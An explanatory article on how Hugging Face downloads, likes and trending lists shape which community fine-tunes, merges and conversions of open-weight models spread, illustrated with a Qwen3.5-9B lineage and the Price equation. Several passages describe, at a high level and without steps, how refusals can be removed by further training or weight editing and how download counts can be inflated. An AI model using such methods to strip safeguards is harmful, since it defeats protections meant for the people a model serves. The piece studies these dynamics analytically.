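# How popularity on model hubs selects among community versions of open-weight AI models

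## Open-weight models, their derivatives and the sites that host them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers, usually billions of them, that a developer sets by training and that determine how the model responds. Companies such as Alibaba, Meta and Google publish weights on model hubs, which are public sites that host, rank and distribute models. The largest hub is Hugging Face. People often download a model, change it and upload the new version, which others then download and change again.

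Lambert and Brand (2026) prefer "open-weight" to "open-source" as the more precise term in *The ATOM Report*, a survey of who uses these models. "Open-weight" covers any weights on the platform, regardless of the licence or how much the developer has disclosed about how the model was made.

### From Alibaba's release to a home computer

Alibaba released the Qwen3.5 family of language models in February 2026. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, has about nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards and popular for that reason. Among the about 1,500 language models that Lambert and Brand track, those with seven to nine billion parameters account for a third of all downloads, more than any other size. Qwen3.5-9B is the base model in this example, the model from which other people made new ones. A derivative is any model made from another by training, combining, converting or editing its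 weights.

The first derivative here is Empero's *Qwable-9B-Claude-Fable-5*, which appeared on 15 June 2026 according to Featherless' *Qwable-9B-Claude-Fable-5* (2026), a listing by a service that runs models for its customers. It is a fine-tune, meaning that Empero trained Alibaba's weights further on extra data, in this case outputs from two stronger systems. These were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and an agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to work in a computer's command line. Empero trained the small model to imitate how those systems reason and use tools over long coding tasks, a method developers call distillation. Empero let the training change all the model's weights, and released the result while its safety tests were still under way.

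Two and a half weeks later, on 2 July, a user called ZeroXClem set out to combine several of these fine-tunes into one model. Using a snapshot of the hub's download figures, ZeroXClem (2026) picked the four most-downloaded fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-9B that had Claude Fable 5 as their teacher and that the merging software could handle. Empero's was among them. The result, which Featherless' *Qwen3.5-9B-Fable-5-Quad-Stock* (2026) dates to 3 July, is a merge, a derivative made by combining the weights of two or more models without further training. All four parents started from the same base, so each weight in one has a counterpart at the same position in the others, and software can blend them position by position (a section below explains the arithmetic). ZeroXClem reported one test of quality, a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge, on which the merge scored 71.2, barely above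 the 71.1 of Alibaba's original.

The last step is to convert the merge into a smaller file. At 16 bits per parameter it takes up nearly 19 gigabytes, too much for most home graphics cards. ZeroXClem therefore also published copies that round most parameters to about four bits each, a process called quantisation, which shrinks the language part of the model to between 5 and 6 gigabytes. The copies are in GGUF, which the security researcher Düzgün (2026) describes in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* as the format people usually use to share models for local use. Free programs such as LM Studio can open these files on an ordinary computer. Someone who runs one is using a model three steps removed from Alibaba's original, and may never have heard of Empero.

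A derivative's lineage is the chain or branching network that links it to its base model. Empero's fine-tune is also the largest ingredient, at a weight of 0.52, in a second merge, interpolators' *FableOpus 9B TIES*. Another account, bingleai, then converted that merge into five GGUF files of different sizes, published as *FableOpus-9B-TIES GGUF*. Other people have therefore carried the effects of Empero's training, good or bad, into at least two further models without needing permission.

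Hobbyists can make such models with little equipment. One stacked two other Qwen3.5-9B fine-tunes, placing all 32 layers of one above all 32 of the other, according to a description preserved in *Qwopus-GLM-18B-Merged-GGUF*, a re-upload by the account botp. The stacked model tended to garble computer code, so its maker repaired it with an adapter, a small set of additional weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. In the common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the trainer adds the product of two narrow tables of weights to a large one. A table of 4,096 by 4,096, the width of this model, holds about 16.8 million numbers. At the setting the hobbyist used, the two narrow tables together hold about 524,000, or 3 per cent as many. Training took some 14 hours on a single consumer graphics card. The repaired model passed 12 of 15 programming tests and the raw one passed 11, which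 is too small a difference to prove much, although the maker also reports far cleaner web pages. The converted file is 9.2 gigabytes and fits on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory.

Nearly all of these particulars come from model cards, the description pages that uploaders write for their own models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that a third had no card and that the median card ran to about 240 words. Cards cover only what their writers chose to test and mention. ZeroXClem's card includes a table of generation speeds and a line that makes users responsible for safety and moderation, but no test of whether the merge still declines requests that Alibaba's original would have declined.

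### Refusals, and who can change them

A refusal is a trained response in which a model declines a request. Initial training on large amounts of text gives a model no particular tendency to decline anything. Developers add that tendency afterwards by training the model on examples or ratings that favor declining certain requests, such as a request for working malware. Like the initial training, this adjusts the weights in many small steps until the model is likely to decline requests of that kind. The tendency is therefore stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and arithmetic, and the file contains no separate list of prohibitions.

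A company that offers its model only over the internet keeps the weights on its own machines. Besides training the model to refuse some requests, it can filter requests and answers, keep logs and close accounts. Once a developer publishes the weights, each copy still has the trained refusals, but the other safeguards are missing unless the person running the copy rebuilds them. That person can also make the model refuse less by training it further on examples in which it complies, or by editing the weights directly. Makers label the resulting models "uncensored" or "abliterated", and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported thousands of them on the hub in July 2026.

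A school could use the same access to train its copy to decline more requests than the developer intended, and removing refusals has no technical advantage over adding them. If models with refusals removed turn out to be more common and more popular, the reason is what people want from a downloaded model and which models the hub shows them.

### What a hub does

Each model on a hub has a repository, a folder of files with its own web page, and anyone with an account can create one. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's download history, describes the site as the main global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. Lambert and Brand point to ModelScope as another channel. A company that downloads a model once from Hugging Face and serves it to a million customers adds only one to the model's download count.

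Search matters more as the number of hosted models grows. Hugging Face lets visitors filter its listing by task, size, language, licence, software library and the local program they plan to open the file in. It also records downloads, likes and a trending score for every model, and the next section covers how these determine the order of the listing.

The hub also links derivatives to their parents. An uploader names the parent in the repository's metadata, a block of structured labels, and the hub turns that label into a link, so a visitor to Alibaba's page can browse the fine-tunes, adapters, merges and conversions that other people have made from the model. Researchers use the same labels to draw family trees. Laufer and colleagues drew one for IBM's language model Granite 3.1, with 147 members over five generations. IBM's original had 18 children, 13 conversions and five fine-tunes, and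 only two, both fine-tunes, had children of their own. Most conversions in the family had no children, and people who made further derivatives built on fine-tunes.

Counts of derivatives depend on the counting rule because the links between models rest on what uploaders declare. Hugging Face's spring survey (2026) credited Alibaba's Qwen models with more than 113,000 derivatives, or more than 200,000 counting every model with a Qwen tag. By the summer the narrower count had reached 151,448, and Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's estimate that people were adding 180 to 210 a day. Lambert and Brand use a stricter rule that excludes GGUF copies and anything with five downloads or fewer.

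The hub as a whole has grown at a similar pace. Hugging Face reported more than 2 million public models and 13 million users for 2025. According to Hugging Face figures relayed by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), the number of model repositories rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, or by about 2,500 a day. On 26 November 2026 Düzgün scanned every public model repository on the site for malware and counted 3,273,389. Hugging Face's autumn survey, as reported by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), found that software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the new repositories of all kinds in September.

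Most of these models have hardly any users. In the summer figures, 85.6 per cent of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 per cent of repositories accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads. The spring survey put the share below 200 downloads at only about half, which implies roughly a million models above that threshold, compared with about 430,000 in the summer. Lifetime downloads cannot fall, so the two surveys must have counted differently. In both, a small minority of models gets most of the attention.

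### How a trait could spread with nobody in charge

No single party controls this process. Alibaba doesn't decide who fine-tunes Qwen3.5-9B or for what purpose, Empero had no say in ZeroXClem's merge, and Hugging Face sets the rules of its rankings but doesn't choose which model the next person will build on. The claim examined here is that the process may still spread particular traits, in directions that the original developer did not intend and can no longer reverse. The two traits of most concern are the absence of refusals and agentic behaviour (carrying out multi-step tasks with tools and little human input). If the models that people download, like and build on have those traits, the traits should become more common with each round of copying, even if no uploader intends this.

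This is an argument from natural selection, and it needs the same ingredients as in biology: variation, differential copying and inheritance.

Variation means that the models differ from one another in the trait. It is the easiest ingredient to find on a hub that receives thousands of new models a day. Some derivatives of Qwen3.5-9B imitate Claude, and others imitate GLM-5.1, a Chinese model. People have also uploaded both models that refuse many requests and models that refuse almost none.

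Differential copying means that people copy or build on some variants more than others, partly because of the trait in question. The download figures show that copying is uneven, and ZeroXClem's merge is a direct example because its parents were chosen by download count. It is much harder to show that the trait contributed. ZeroXClem's four parents may have been popular because they were agentic, because their names included the words "Fable 5", or because their makers uploaded them early. If the reason was the name, any other habit the four had in common also went into the merge, even though it hadn't made them popular. Even when a trait does become more common, selection may not be the cause, because makers may be adding it to new models on purpose. Telling these explanations apart takes a formal test, which a later section describes.

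A derivative can be expected to inherit its parent's traits, because a fine-tune starts from the parent's weights and a conversion only rounds them. Laufer and colleagues found that models from the same family are more alike than models picked at random. But they compared the models' metadata, such as licence, language and task labels, and the text of their model cards, and an uploader can simply copy a licence label from the parent. To find out whether a tendency to refuse requests, or not to refuse them, survives further training and merging, one would have to put the same requests to parent and child.

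## How downloads, likes and trending lists decide which models are seen

Hugging Face's model listing shows each model's likes and its downloads over the past 30 days, and visitors can sort by either. By default, the listing sorts models by trending score. The site has more than three million models, too many for anyone to browse in full, so a model's position strongly affects whether strangers open its page. The three numbers depend on different events, and very few people can generate a very large download count.

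### What raises the download count

Hugging Face counts a model's downloads on its own servers by counting requests for a "query file", according to its *Models Download Stats*. For most models this is config.json, a short text file that describes the model's structure, though some software libraries use a different file. Counting requests for every file would inflate the figures for large models, which may be split into dozens of files, relative to small models that fit in one. Each request for the query file adds one download, whether it is a GET, which fetches the file, or a HEAD, which fetches only details such as its size and version. A program that checks whether its saved copy is up to date can therefore add a download without transferring any weights.

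For GGUF repositories, the hub instead counts each GGUF file downloaded, because each one works on its own. Makers usually offer a model at several levels of precision, and most people download only one. Someone who downloads all five sizes in bingleai's repository of FableOpus conversions adds five downloads. The hub can also undercount. A contributor to the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing* explained that if a repository has no query file that the hub recognises, the counter can stay at zero however many people copy the weights.

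The download count also doesn't distinguish between users. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* warns publishers that download figures are not deduplicated by user, so one person who loads a model on 100 different days can add 100 downloads. For datasets, the hub counts all the files that one internet address requests from a dataset within five minutes as a single download, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, but it has no such window for models. Companies on Hugging Face's Enterprise Plus plan can pay extra for anonymised request logs of their own models and work out the number of separate downloaders, while everyone else sees only the total. James, in *Analytics for model downloads*, described a model with a million downloads and no way to tell people who asked how others were using it.

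The hub publishes download counts for the past 30 days and for all time. The 30-day count can fall as old days drop out of the window, but the all-time count should only rise. In June 2026, however, a user who recorded the all-time count every day saw it fall for several popular models. Between 8 and 13 June, the total for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B went from 19.7 million to 18.0 million, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost more than a tenth of its downloads. Hugging Face staff replied in the thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, that they knew about the issue and were working on it. A loss of a tenth is far too small to explain the gap between the spring and summer surveys.

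### Downloads without people, and people without downloads

In *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, a user called jodiak reported 11 downloads on a private model they had uploaded but never used. A reply confirmed jodiak's guess that Hugging Face's own hosted service had loaded the model in the background, and that each load raised the counter. Automatic loading adds far more downloads to popular models. For example, the automatic tests for vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, load a small Meta model called OPT-125M every time they run. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, this kind of traffic gives models from before 2023 a disproportionate share of the raw counts, because old software keeps loading them whether or not anybody uses the result.

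The download count for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings, shows how large the distortion is. The hub counted 1.55 billion downloads of it in the first seven months of 2026, or about 85 a second, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer report. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, by researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere, counted at most one download per user per day and found 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models over more than five years. The periods differ and the hub has grown, but it's hard to believe that one model drew 70 per cent as many users in seven months as all those models did in five years.

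For some rankings, the researchers added another filter, counting only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. They reasoned that people switch to newer models within a year, while automatic software doesn't. The filter helps, but it probably leaves some machine traffic in. Two of the ten most-downloaded repositories of all time on their filtered list are called "misc" and "dependencies". The names suggest that they store parts that other programs fetch, and few people would pick either from a listing.

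Coding agents, programs that write and run software with little supervision, are a newer source of requests. Anthropic's Claude Code sent 67.8 per cent of the agent traffic that Hugging Face identified in April 2026, 6.4 per cent in May and 44.4 per cent in July, according to The AI Wire. Such large swings suggest that a few heavy users, or a change in how the hub recognises agents, can move the totals. Nearly a quarter of July's agent traffic came from programs that the dataset did not yet name. An agent that fetches a model its user asked for is much like any other download tool, and a later section covers agents that choose models themselves.

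All of this inflation is accidental, but deliberate inflation also looks easy under the published rule. A short script can request config.json repeatedly, and the documentation describes no safeguard against this. Outsiders cannot tell how often uploaders do it because the public totals don't show where the requests came from.

Download counts also miss a great deal of real use. Few people can run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on their own equipment, so they use it through a hosting company, and the hub doesn't count that use. Among models whose size the hub records, those above 100 billion parameters account for 1 per cent of all-time downloads, and those below one billion for 83 per cent. Yet the newest models from DeepSeek and Z.ai together took about a fifth of the relevant requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosting companies, according to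 Hugging Face's autumn figures in 凤凰网. Z.ai is a Chinese laboratory that publishes almost nothing below 70 billion parameters. OpenRouter has its own bias, since people go there particularly for models they cannot easily get elsewhere.

Lambert and Brand's ATOM project has tried to correct for size by comparing the ten leading models in each size class. In that comparison, which Hugging Face cites, the median model with one to nine billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as the median model above 100 billion. Much of the apparent dominance of small models therefore comes from how many of them there are, and automated downloads account for some of the rest.

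### Likes and the trending list

Each account on the site can like a model once, and the like stays until its owner withdraws it, so the total covers the model's whole life. Automatic tests do not add likes. But people can like a model without running it, and Hugging Face notes that they also use likes as bookmarks.

The most downloaded models and the most liked models are almost completely different, with only one repository in the top 25 for both in the summer report. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 5,156 likes, or one for every 300,000 of that year's downloads. Inkling-2-Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, collected 6,921 likes in its first 13 days, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B passed 13,000 within a month of its release in August 2026, a record for the platform, 凤凰网 reported. No model published in 2026 had reached the top 25 for downloads by the summer report, and 13 of the 25 were dated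 2022. Some of those are probably older, since the hub did not record creation dates before then.

Whether downloads or likes better reflect what people want is open to dispute. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, a community article from October 2025, ranks accounts by downloads on the assumption that heavily downloaded models are the ones in real use. Part of its case for downloads is that likes unfairly favour organisations with a publicity department and a following. That's a reasonable objection to likes, but raw downloads favour whatever models testing software happens to load. This is less of a problem for community fine-tunes, since few companies build their automatic tests around a hobbyist's model, so a rise in its downloads is more likely to come from people trying it.

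The trending score is harder to assess. Anyone can see the order of the list, and the hub's programming interface returns each model's score, but the page that explains download counting gives no formula for it. An outsider therefore can't work out from the rules how much a recent like counts relative to a recent download, or how fast either loses its value. Three South Korean models were on the list at the same time in February 2026, and in 2025 most newly created trending models were either Chinese or derived from Chinese models, according to Hugging Face. Individual users were the fourth most popular source of new trending models, so an uploader without a company behind them has a chance of trending.

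Hugging Face reports that attention on the hub tends to peak almost immediately after a release and lasts about six weeks for the average model. A ranking that favours recent activity gives new models a better chance of being seen than a ranking by lifetime downloads would. It also makes the first few days very important, which helps a fine-tune released while people are searching for the model it imitates.

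### How few models get the downloads

Hugging Face probably overstated the concentration of downloads when it reported in March 2026 that the 200 most-downloaded models, 0.01 per cent of the total, accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which all four people who wrote the Hugging Face report also worked on, gives the same percentage for a larger group. The researchers listed the top 200 models for each of the 265 weeks between June 2020 and August 2025. Because many models stayed on the list from one week to the next, the lists together contained 2,875 different models, which received 49.6 per cent of downloads. That is about one model in 650, so downloads are still very concentrated, but they are spread over 14 times as many models as Hugging Face reported.

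In the summer report, 1.5 per cent of repositories, or around 44,000 models, received 99.2 per cent of downloads, and the other 98.5 per cent shared 0.8 per cent. These figures are hard to compare with the earlier study, in which more than half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each but together received 2.4 per cent of the total. Repeat downloads are a likely reason for the difference. The study counted each user once a day, whereas the 1.55 billion downloads for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 indicate that the summer report used raw totals. Automated downloads inflate raw totals most for a small number of long-popular models, so human attention is probably less concentrated than the 99.2 per cent figure suggests.

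The concentration of downloads among developers has also changed over time. Before late 2022 the hundred largest developers had more than 90 per cent of downloads, and Google, Meta and OpenAI alone had between 40 and 60 per cent. The release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights, brought in thousands of hobbyists who made their own versions. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 grew from 20 per cent to more than half. In 2025 the trend reversed as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen became more popular, and together they had 14 per cent of downloads in the study's final year. The ten most popular models created that year together had about 13 per cent.

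Downloads are again much more concentrated by raw count. In the October 2025 ranking by account, the top 50 accounts received 80.22 per cent of the hub's downloads.

### How an early lead grows

Downloads would be unequal if some models were much better than others, but also if all the models were identical and people tended to pick whatever others had picked. Sociologists call this second process cumulative advantage, and its effect can be strong.

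Suppose two identical models, A and B, start with one download each, and each new user picks between them in proportion to their past downloads. The first user picks A with probability 1/2. If that happens, A has two downloads out of three, so the second user picks A with probability 2/3. The chance that both users pick A is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By symmetry, the chance that both pick B is also 1/3, which leaves a 1/3 chance that they pick different models.

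The pattern holds for any number of users. After *n* users, A may have gained anything from 0 to *n* downloads, and each of those *n* + 1 results has probability 1/(*n* + 1). Any particular sequence in which *k* users pick A and *n* − *k* pick B has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, whatever the order of the picks. There are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences, so the probability that A gains exactly *k* downloads is the product of the two, 1/(*n* + 1). With many users, A's final share is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. It falls below 10 per cent one time in ten and above 90 per cent one time in ten, so a split at least as uneven as 90 to 10 occurs one time in five.

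If the same 1,000 users ignored each other and chose by coin toss, A would almost always get between 45 and 55 per cent of the downloads, and a 90 to 10 split would essentially never happen. Under cumulative advantage the split also stabilises, because one more download hardly changes a total of thousands. Anyone comparing the two models a month later would see a large, steady gap and might well conclude that the leader was nine times as good.

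Quality matters in this model if users can detect it, but its effect takes a long time to show. If A is 10 per cent more attractive, so that each of its past downloads counts as 1.1 when the next user chooses, it takes nearly all the downloads given unlimited time. But after 10,000 downloads, it still trails B about three times in ten. A typical community model loses most of its audience within weeks and never gets near 10,000 downloads. Chance differences in early downloads could therefore easily hide a slight preference for some trait, such as fewer refusals, though they would be much less likely to hide a strong preference.

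The best evidence on how real people choose comes from an experiment with songs. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a site for teenagers. Visitors could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to a group that saw only the names of the songs and bands, and the rest to one of eight separate "worlds" that also showed how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so the researchers could observe the same market develop eight times.

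In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than in the independent group, which saw no download counts. The most successful songs also differed from world to world. Quality, as measured in the independent group, predicted success only loosely. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 on quality, first in one world and 40th in another. The page layout also made a difference. In the first half of the experiment, the songs appeared in a random grid with the counts beside them. In the second half, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, and both inequality and unpredictability increased.

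A hub's sorted listing is closer to that column than to the grid, though quality should count for more on a hub. People who download models can read test scores and file sizes, they often need something specific, and a bad model fails in ways that a bad song doesn't. But a visitor to the music site could sample any song in a few minutes, whereas few people will download 20 gigabytes of weights just to compare, and many models are documented so poorly that they are hard to judge from the page alone. ZeroXClem picked the parents of a merge by download count, which shows that popularity can influence even people who know the software well.

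Salganik and Watts later tested whether false popularity can become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), they reversed the songs' displayed popularity, so that the least downloaded appeared to be the most downloaded, and let new visitors choose. Most songs moved towards their false position and stayed there, though the very best eventually recovered. If the same holds on a model hub, an uploader who inflates a download counter early may earn real downloads later, and an automatic test that loads a model may unintentionally have the same effect.

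### The accounts that make models run at home

Model developers seldom make the conversions that home users rely on. Alibaba's Qwen team had published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models on the hub in the summer of 2026, according to The AI Wire. The number of GGUF repositories grew by 464 per cent in the first seven months of 2026, while the number for Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library, grew by 16 per cent.

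A few of these accounts receive a large share of downloads. In the last year covered by *Economies of Open Intelligence*, lmstudio-community, which repackages models for the LM Studio program, had 16.4 per cent of the downloads of newly created models, more than DeepSeek and Qwen combined. Together with comfy, which serves a popular image-making program, and mlx-community, which prepares models for Apple's chips, it had more than 22 per cent. Among the popular models the paper examines in detail, quantised versions rose from 3.8 per cent of downloads in 2024 to 12.2 per cent in 2025, while merges fell from 3.8 per cent in 2023 to 1.3 per cent in 2025. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised and ready-to-train versions, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub, according to the summer report as quoted by Constellation Research.

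The people who run these accounts choose which of the day's thousands of new models to convert and at what precision, and home users rarely see those choices. Hugging Face's spring report describes such intermediaries as steering a meaningful part of what typical users can run. The hub's filters now strengthen this influence. Since June 2026, visitors have been able to limit the listing to models that fit their graphics card or chip, and to combine this with a filter for the program they use, according to Hugging Face's changelog (2026). With both filters on, a fine-tune that nobody has converted for that program does not appear, however many likes it has.

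Being ignored by the large converters is a weak barrier, because conversion software is free and a maker can convert a model in an evening. Small accounts such as ZeroXClem and bingleai already make their own files. But a maker can't easily match a large account's following, its reputation for files that work, or the place in the lists that its past downloads have earned. The large converters therefore influence which models people notice more than which ones they could run if they went looking. Refusal-removed models show a similar dependence on a few accounts.

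Conversions also split a model's downloads across repositories. When someone downloads a GGUF copy of a fine-tune, the hub counts the download for the converter's repository, not the fine-tune's. For some analyses, *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes downloads of derivatives to their base model, which shows whose original work people rely on. But this hides the difference between a model that refuses requests and a derivative that doesn't, since both add to the same total. Finding out whether a trait helped a particular fine-tune spread would require adding the fine-tune's own downloads to those of all its conversions, as far as uploaders have declared them.

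## Telling selection by popularity from deliberate modification and luck

If models without refusals go from a tenth of a hub's derivatives to a third, there are at least three possible reasons. People may build on such models more than on others, which is selection. Makers may keep removing refusals from ordinary models, which is directed modification and can happen even if hardly anyone wants the results. Or a few models without refusals may have become popular for an unrelated reason, and their descendants inherited the trait. Biologists and anthropologists have long had to tell such explanations apart when studying genes, first names and pottery, and their methods work fairly well for models.

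### Splitting a change into two parts

George Price, an American scientist working in London, published an equation in 1970 that splits any change in the average of a trait from one generation to the next:

change in mean trait = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Each model in the parent generation has a trait value, *z*. For refusals, the simplest choice is 1 for a model without them and 0 for a model with them, so that the mean of *z* is the share of models without refusals. A model has *w* descendants, and *w̄* is the mean of *w* over all parents. Δ*z* is the average trait value of a model's descendants minus the model's own value, so it is 0 if they all have the same value as their parent. E is the average over all parents. Cov(*w*, *z*), the covariance, is the average of *w* × *z* minus the average of *w* times the average of *z*. It is positive if models without refusals have more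 descendants on average than models with them.

The equation follows from weighting each parent by its number of descendants, which makes the next generation's average E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*))/*w̄*. Subtracting the parents' average leaves the selection term, Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄*, plus the modification term, E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

Suppose 10 of 100 derivatives lack refusals and have an average of three descendants each, while the other 90 have an average of one. Let *w* be a derivative's number of descendants, and let *z* be 1 if it lacks refusals and 0 otherwise. The mean of *w* is (30 + 90)/100 = 1.2, and the mean of *w* × *z* is 30/100 = 0.3. The covariance is therefore 0.3 − 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the selection term is 0.18/1.2 = 0.15. If every descendant has the same value of *z* as its parent, the share without refusals rises by 15 percentage points, from 10 to 25 per cent. Counting directly gives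 the same share, 30 of 120 descendants.

Now suppose makers also remove refusals from 10 per cent of the ordinary models' descendants, or nine of the 90. The share becomes 39 out of 120, or 32.5 per cent. The selection term is still 15 points. Each of the 90 ordinary parents now has a Δ*z* of 0.1, so the modification term is (90 × 0.1/100)/1.2 = 0.075, and directed modification accounts for the extra 7.5 points.

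Quite different histories can lead to the same 32.5 per cent:

| What happened | Average descendants of a model without refusals | Average descendants of an ordinary model | Ordinary models' descendants that lose refusals | Final share without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and modification | 3 | 1 | 10% | 32.5% |
| Selection only | 4⅓ | 1 | none | 32.5% |
| Modification only | 1 | 1 | 25% | 32.5% |

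Someone who knew only a type's share before and after could not tell selection from deliberate modification or luck, but the cause affects later generations. If a type leaves three descendants for every one left by an ordinary model, selection alone raises its share from 10 to 25, 50, 75 and then 90 per cent in four generations. If there is no selection and makers convert one in ten of the ordinary models' descendants to that type, its share reaches only 41 per cent in the same time. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) proves that if each type's number of descendants stays fixed, selection alone eventually leaves only the types with the most descendants.

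On a real hub, old models stay on the site after people have built on them, so the share among all 220 models in the example, parents included, would be 22 per cent. New models with no parent on the hub also change the average, and neither term accounts for that change.

People have long disputed how much the equation explains, because it holds for any set of numbers. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) recounts that Nowak and Highfield criticised the claim that it applies universally as a mere tautology. Steven Frank, its main champion, considers that generality a strength. For model hubs, both sides have a point. The equation reliably sorts a change into parts, but a positive selection term shows only that models without refusals left more descendants, perhaps because they were smaller, came out earlier or had "Claude" in their names.

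The modification term also mixes deliberate and accidental change. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, a study of online communities, treats the whole term as random change, but much of the change on a model hub is deliberate. Some is accidental, since a maker can weaken refusals without meaning to, as a later section explains. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) draws a similar line for AI systems, between "Darwinian" selection among existing variants and "Lamarckian" evolution, in which later models inherit learned improvements. For human culture, Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, used the Price equation to argue that apparent design may owe more to how people change things as they pass them on than to selection. Model-making is at least as deliberate as most culture, so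 its modification term is probably large too.

### How far luck can carry a trait

Chance can also produce a large selection term. In the example, the ten models without refusals had 30 of the 120 descendants. If 120 makers had each picked a parent at random, those ten models would have had 12 descendants on average, and 30 or more about twice in a million tries, which seems to rule out luck.

But makers don't pick independently. As the previous section showed, an early lead tends to grow. Suppose that 99 of the 100 models left one descendant each and one popular model left 21. If the popular model happened to be one of the ten without refusals, those ten would again have left 30 descendants, and the selection term would again be 15 points. The chance of that happening by luck is one in ten. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many separate parents succeeded, and a thousand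 descendants of one popular model are very little evidence of why people chose it.

Researchers need a baseline that includes this kind of copying. *Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) proposed the neutral model from population genetics, in which individuals have no preference among variants. A population has *N* individuals, each with one variant, such as a first name. At every step, *N* new individuals replace them. Each copies a randomly chosen individual from the previous step or, with a small probability μ, invents a new variant. A variant's chance of being copied therefore depends only on how common it already is.

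Pure copying was enough to make a few variants very common in simulations with 125 to 1,000 individuals over 1,000 steps, while most variants stayed rare or disappeared. How unevenly the variants are distributed depends on the number of inventions per step, *N*μ, where *N* is the number of individuals and μ is the invention rate. Two randomly chosen individuals have the same variant with probability 1/(1 + 2*N*μ). For 250 individuals, that is one in three if μ is 0.004 and one in 65 if μ is 0.128.

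Bentley and his colleagues found the same lopsided pattern in the first names of 6.3 million Americans and in the motifs on pottery from a Neolithic valley in Germany. The pattern fitted citations of US patents less well, holding only for patents with more than about ten citations. Uneven downloads on a hub are likewise no evidence that the most downloaded models are better. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) supports this, since the highly ranked models in its tests did not consistently outperform less popular ones.

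Researchers can also test the neutral model's prediction that, among variants that appeared at about the same time, differences in frequency grow while the average frequency stays the same. Under pure copying, the share of models without refusals would rise in some families and fall in others, with no overall trend. A steady rise across many unrelated families would need another explanation.

A snapshot of popularity is weak evidence of how people choose, because different kinds of copying can produce the same pattern, a problem that *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* calls equifinality. Earlier studies of first names could not reject the neutral model from how common each name was. *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (Newberry and Plotkin, 2021) used year-by-year records for 245 million Americans instead, and rejected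 it easily. Rare names, at about one birth in 10,000, tended to grow by 1.4 per cent a year, while the most common names shrank by 1.6 per cent. Parents were apparently avoiding names that had become too popular.

Newberry and Plotkin compared biblical names with other names that were equally common at the time and found that the biblical names grew faster at every level of popularity. Comparing models that are equally popular today, with and without refusals, would similarly separate the effect of the trait from the effect of an existing lead. The models should also be of similar age, because novelty may affect popularity too. Newberry and Plotkin found that a taste for novelty could reproduce the booms and busts in the popularity of dog breeds, and attention to a new model usually fades within weeks.

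A study that tries to separate selection by popularity from deliberate modification and luck would have to include the models that failed to spread. *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (2017) argues that rare variants are critical for telling neutral copying from a preference for novelty, but studies of model hubs usually drop rare models before the analysis.

### What the records of 1.86 million models show

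Laufer and colleagues did the largest study of inheritance on a hub, judging how alike two models are from their metadata and model cards. They applied three similarity measures to each, and all six combinations gave broadly the same result. None of the measures involved running a model, so two models could score as near-identical even if one refused every request and the other refused none.

The researchers restricted this analysis to fine-tunes. They left out adapters and conversions because these seldom have descendants, and merges because a model with several parents breaks the tree structure the method relies on. Merges were also much rarer than other derivatives.

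Within families, siblings (fine-tunes of the same parent) were more alike than parent and child. Random mutation would produce the opposite. Suppose each child has a 20 per cent chance of changing its parent's licence, and no two children choose the same new one. A child then matches its parent 80 per cent of the time, while two siblings match only if neither has changed, which happens 64 per cent of the time. If instead 80 per cent of children switch to the same new licence, a child matches its parent 20 per cent of the time, and two siblings match 68 per cent of the time, usually because both have switched. In this simple case, siblings are more alike than parent and child only if more than half of the children make the same change.

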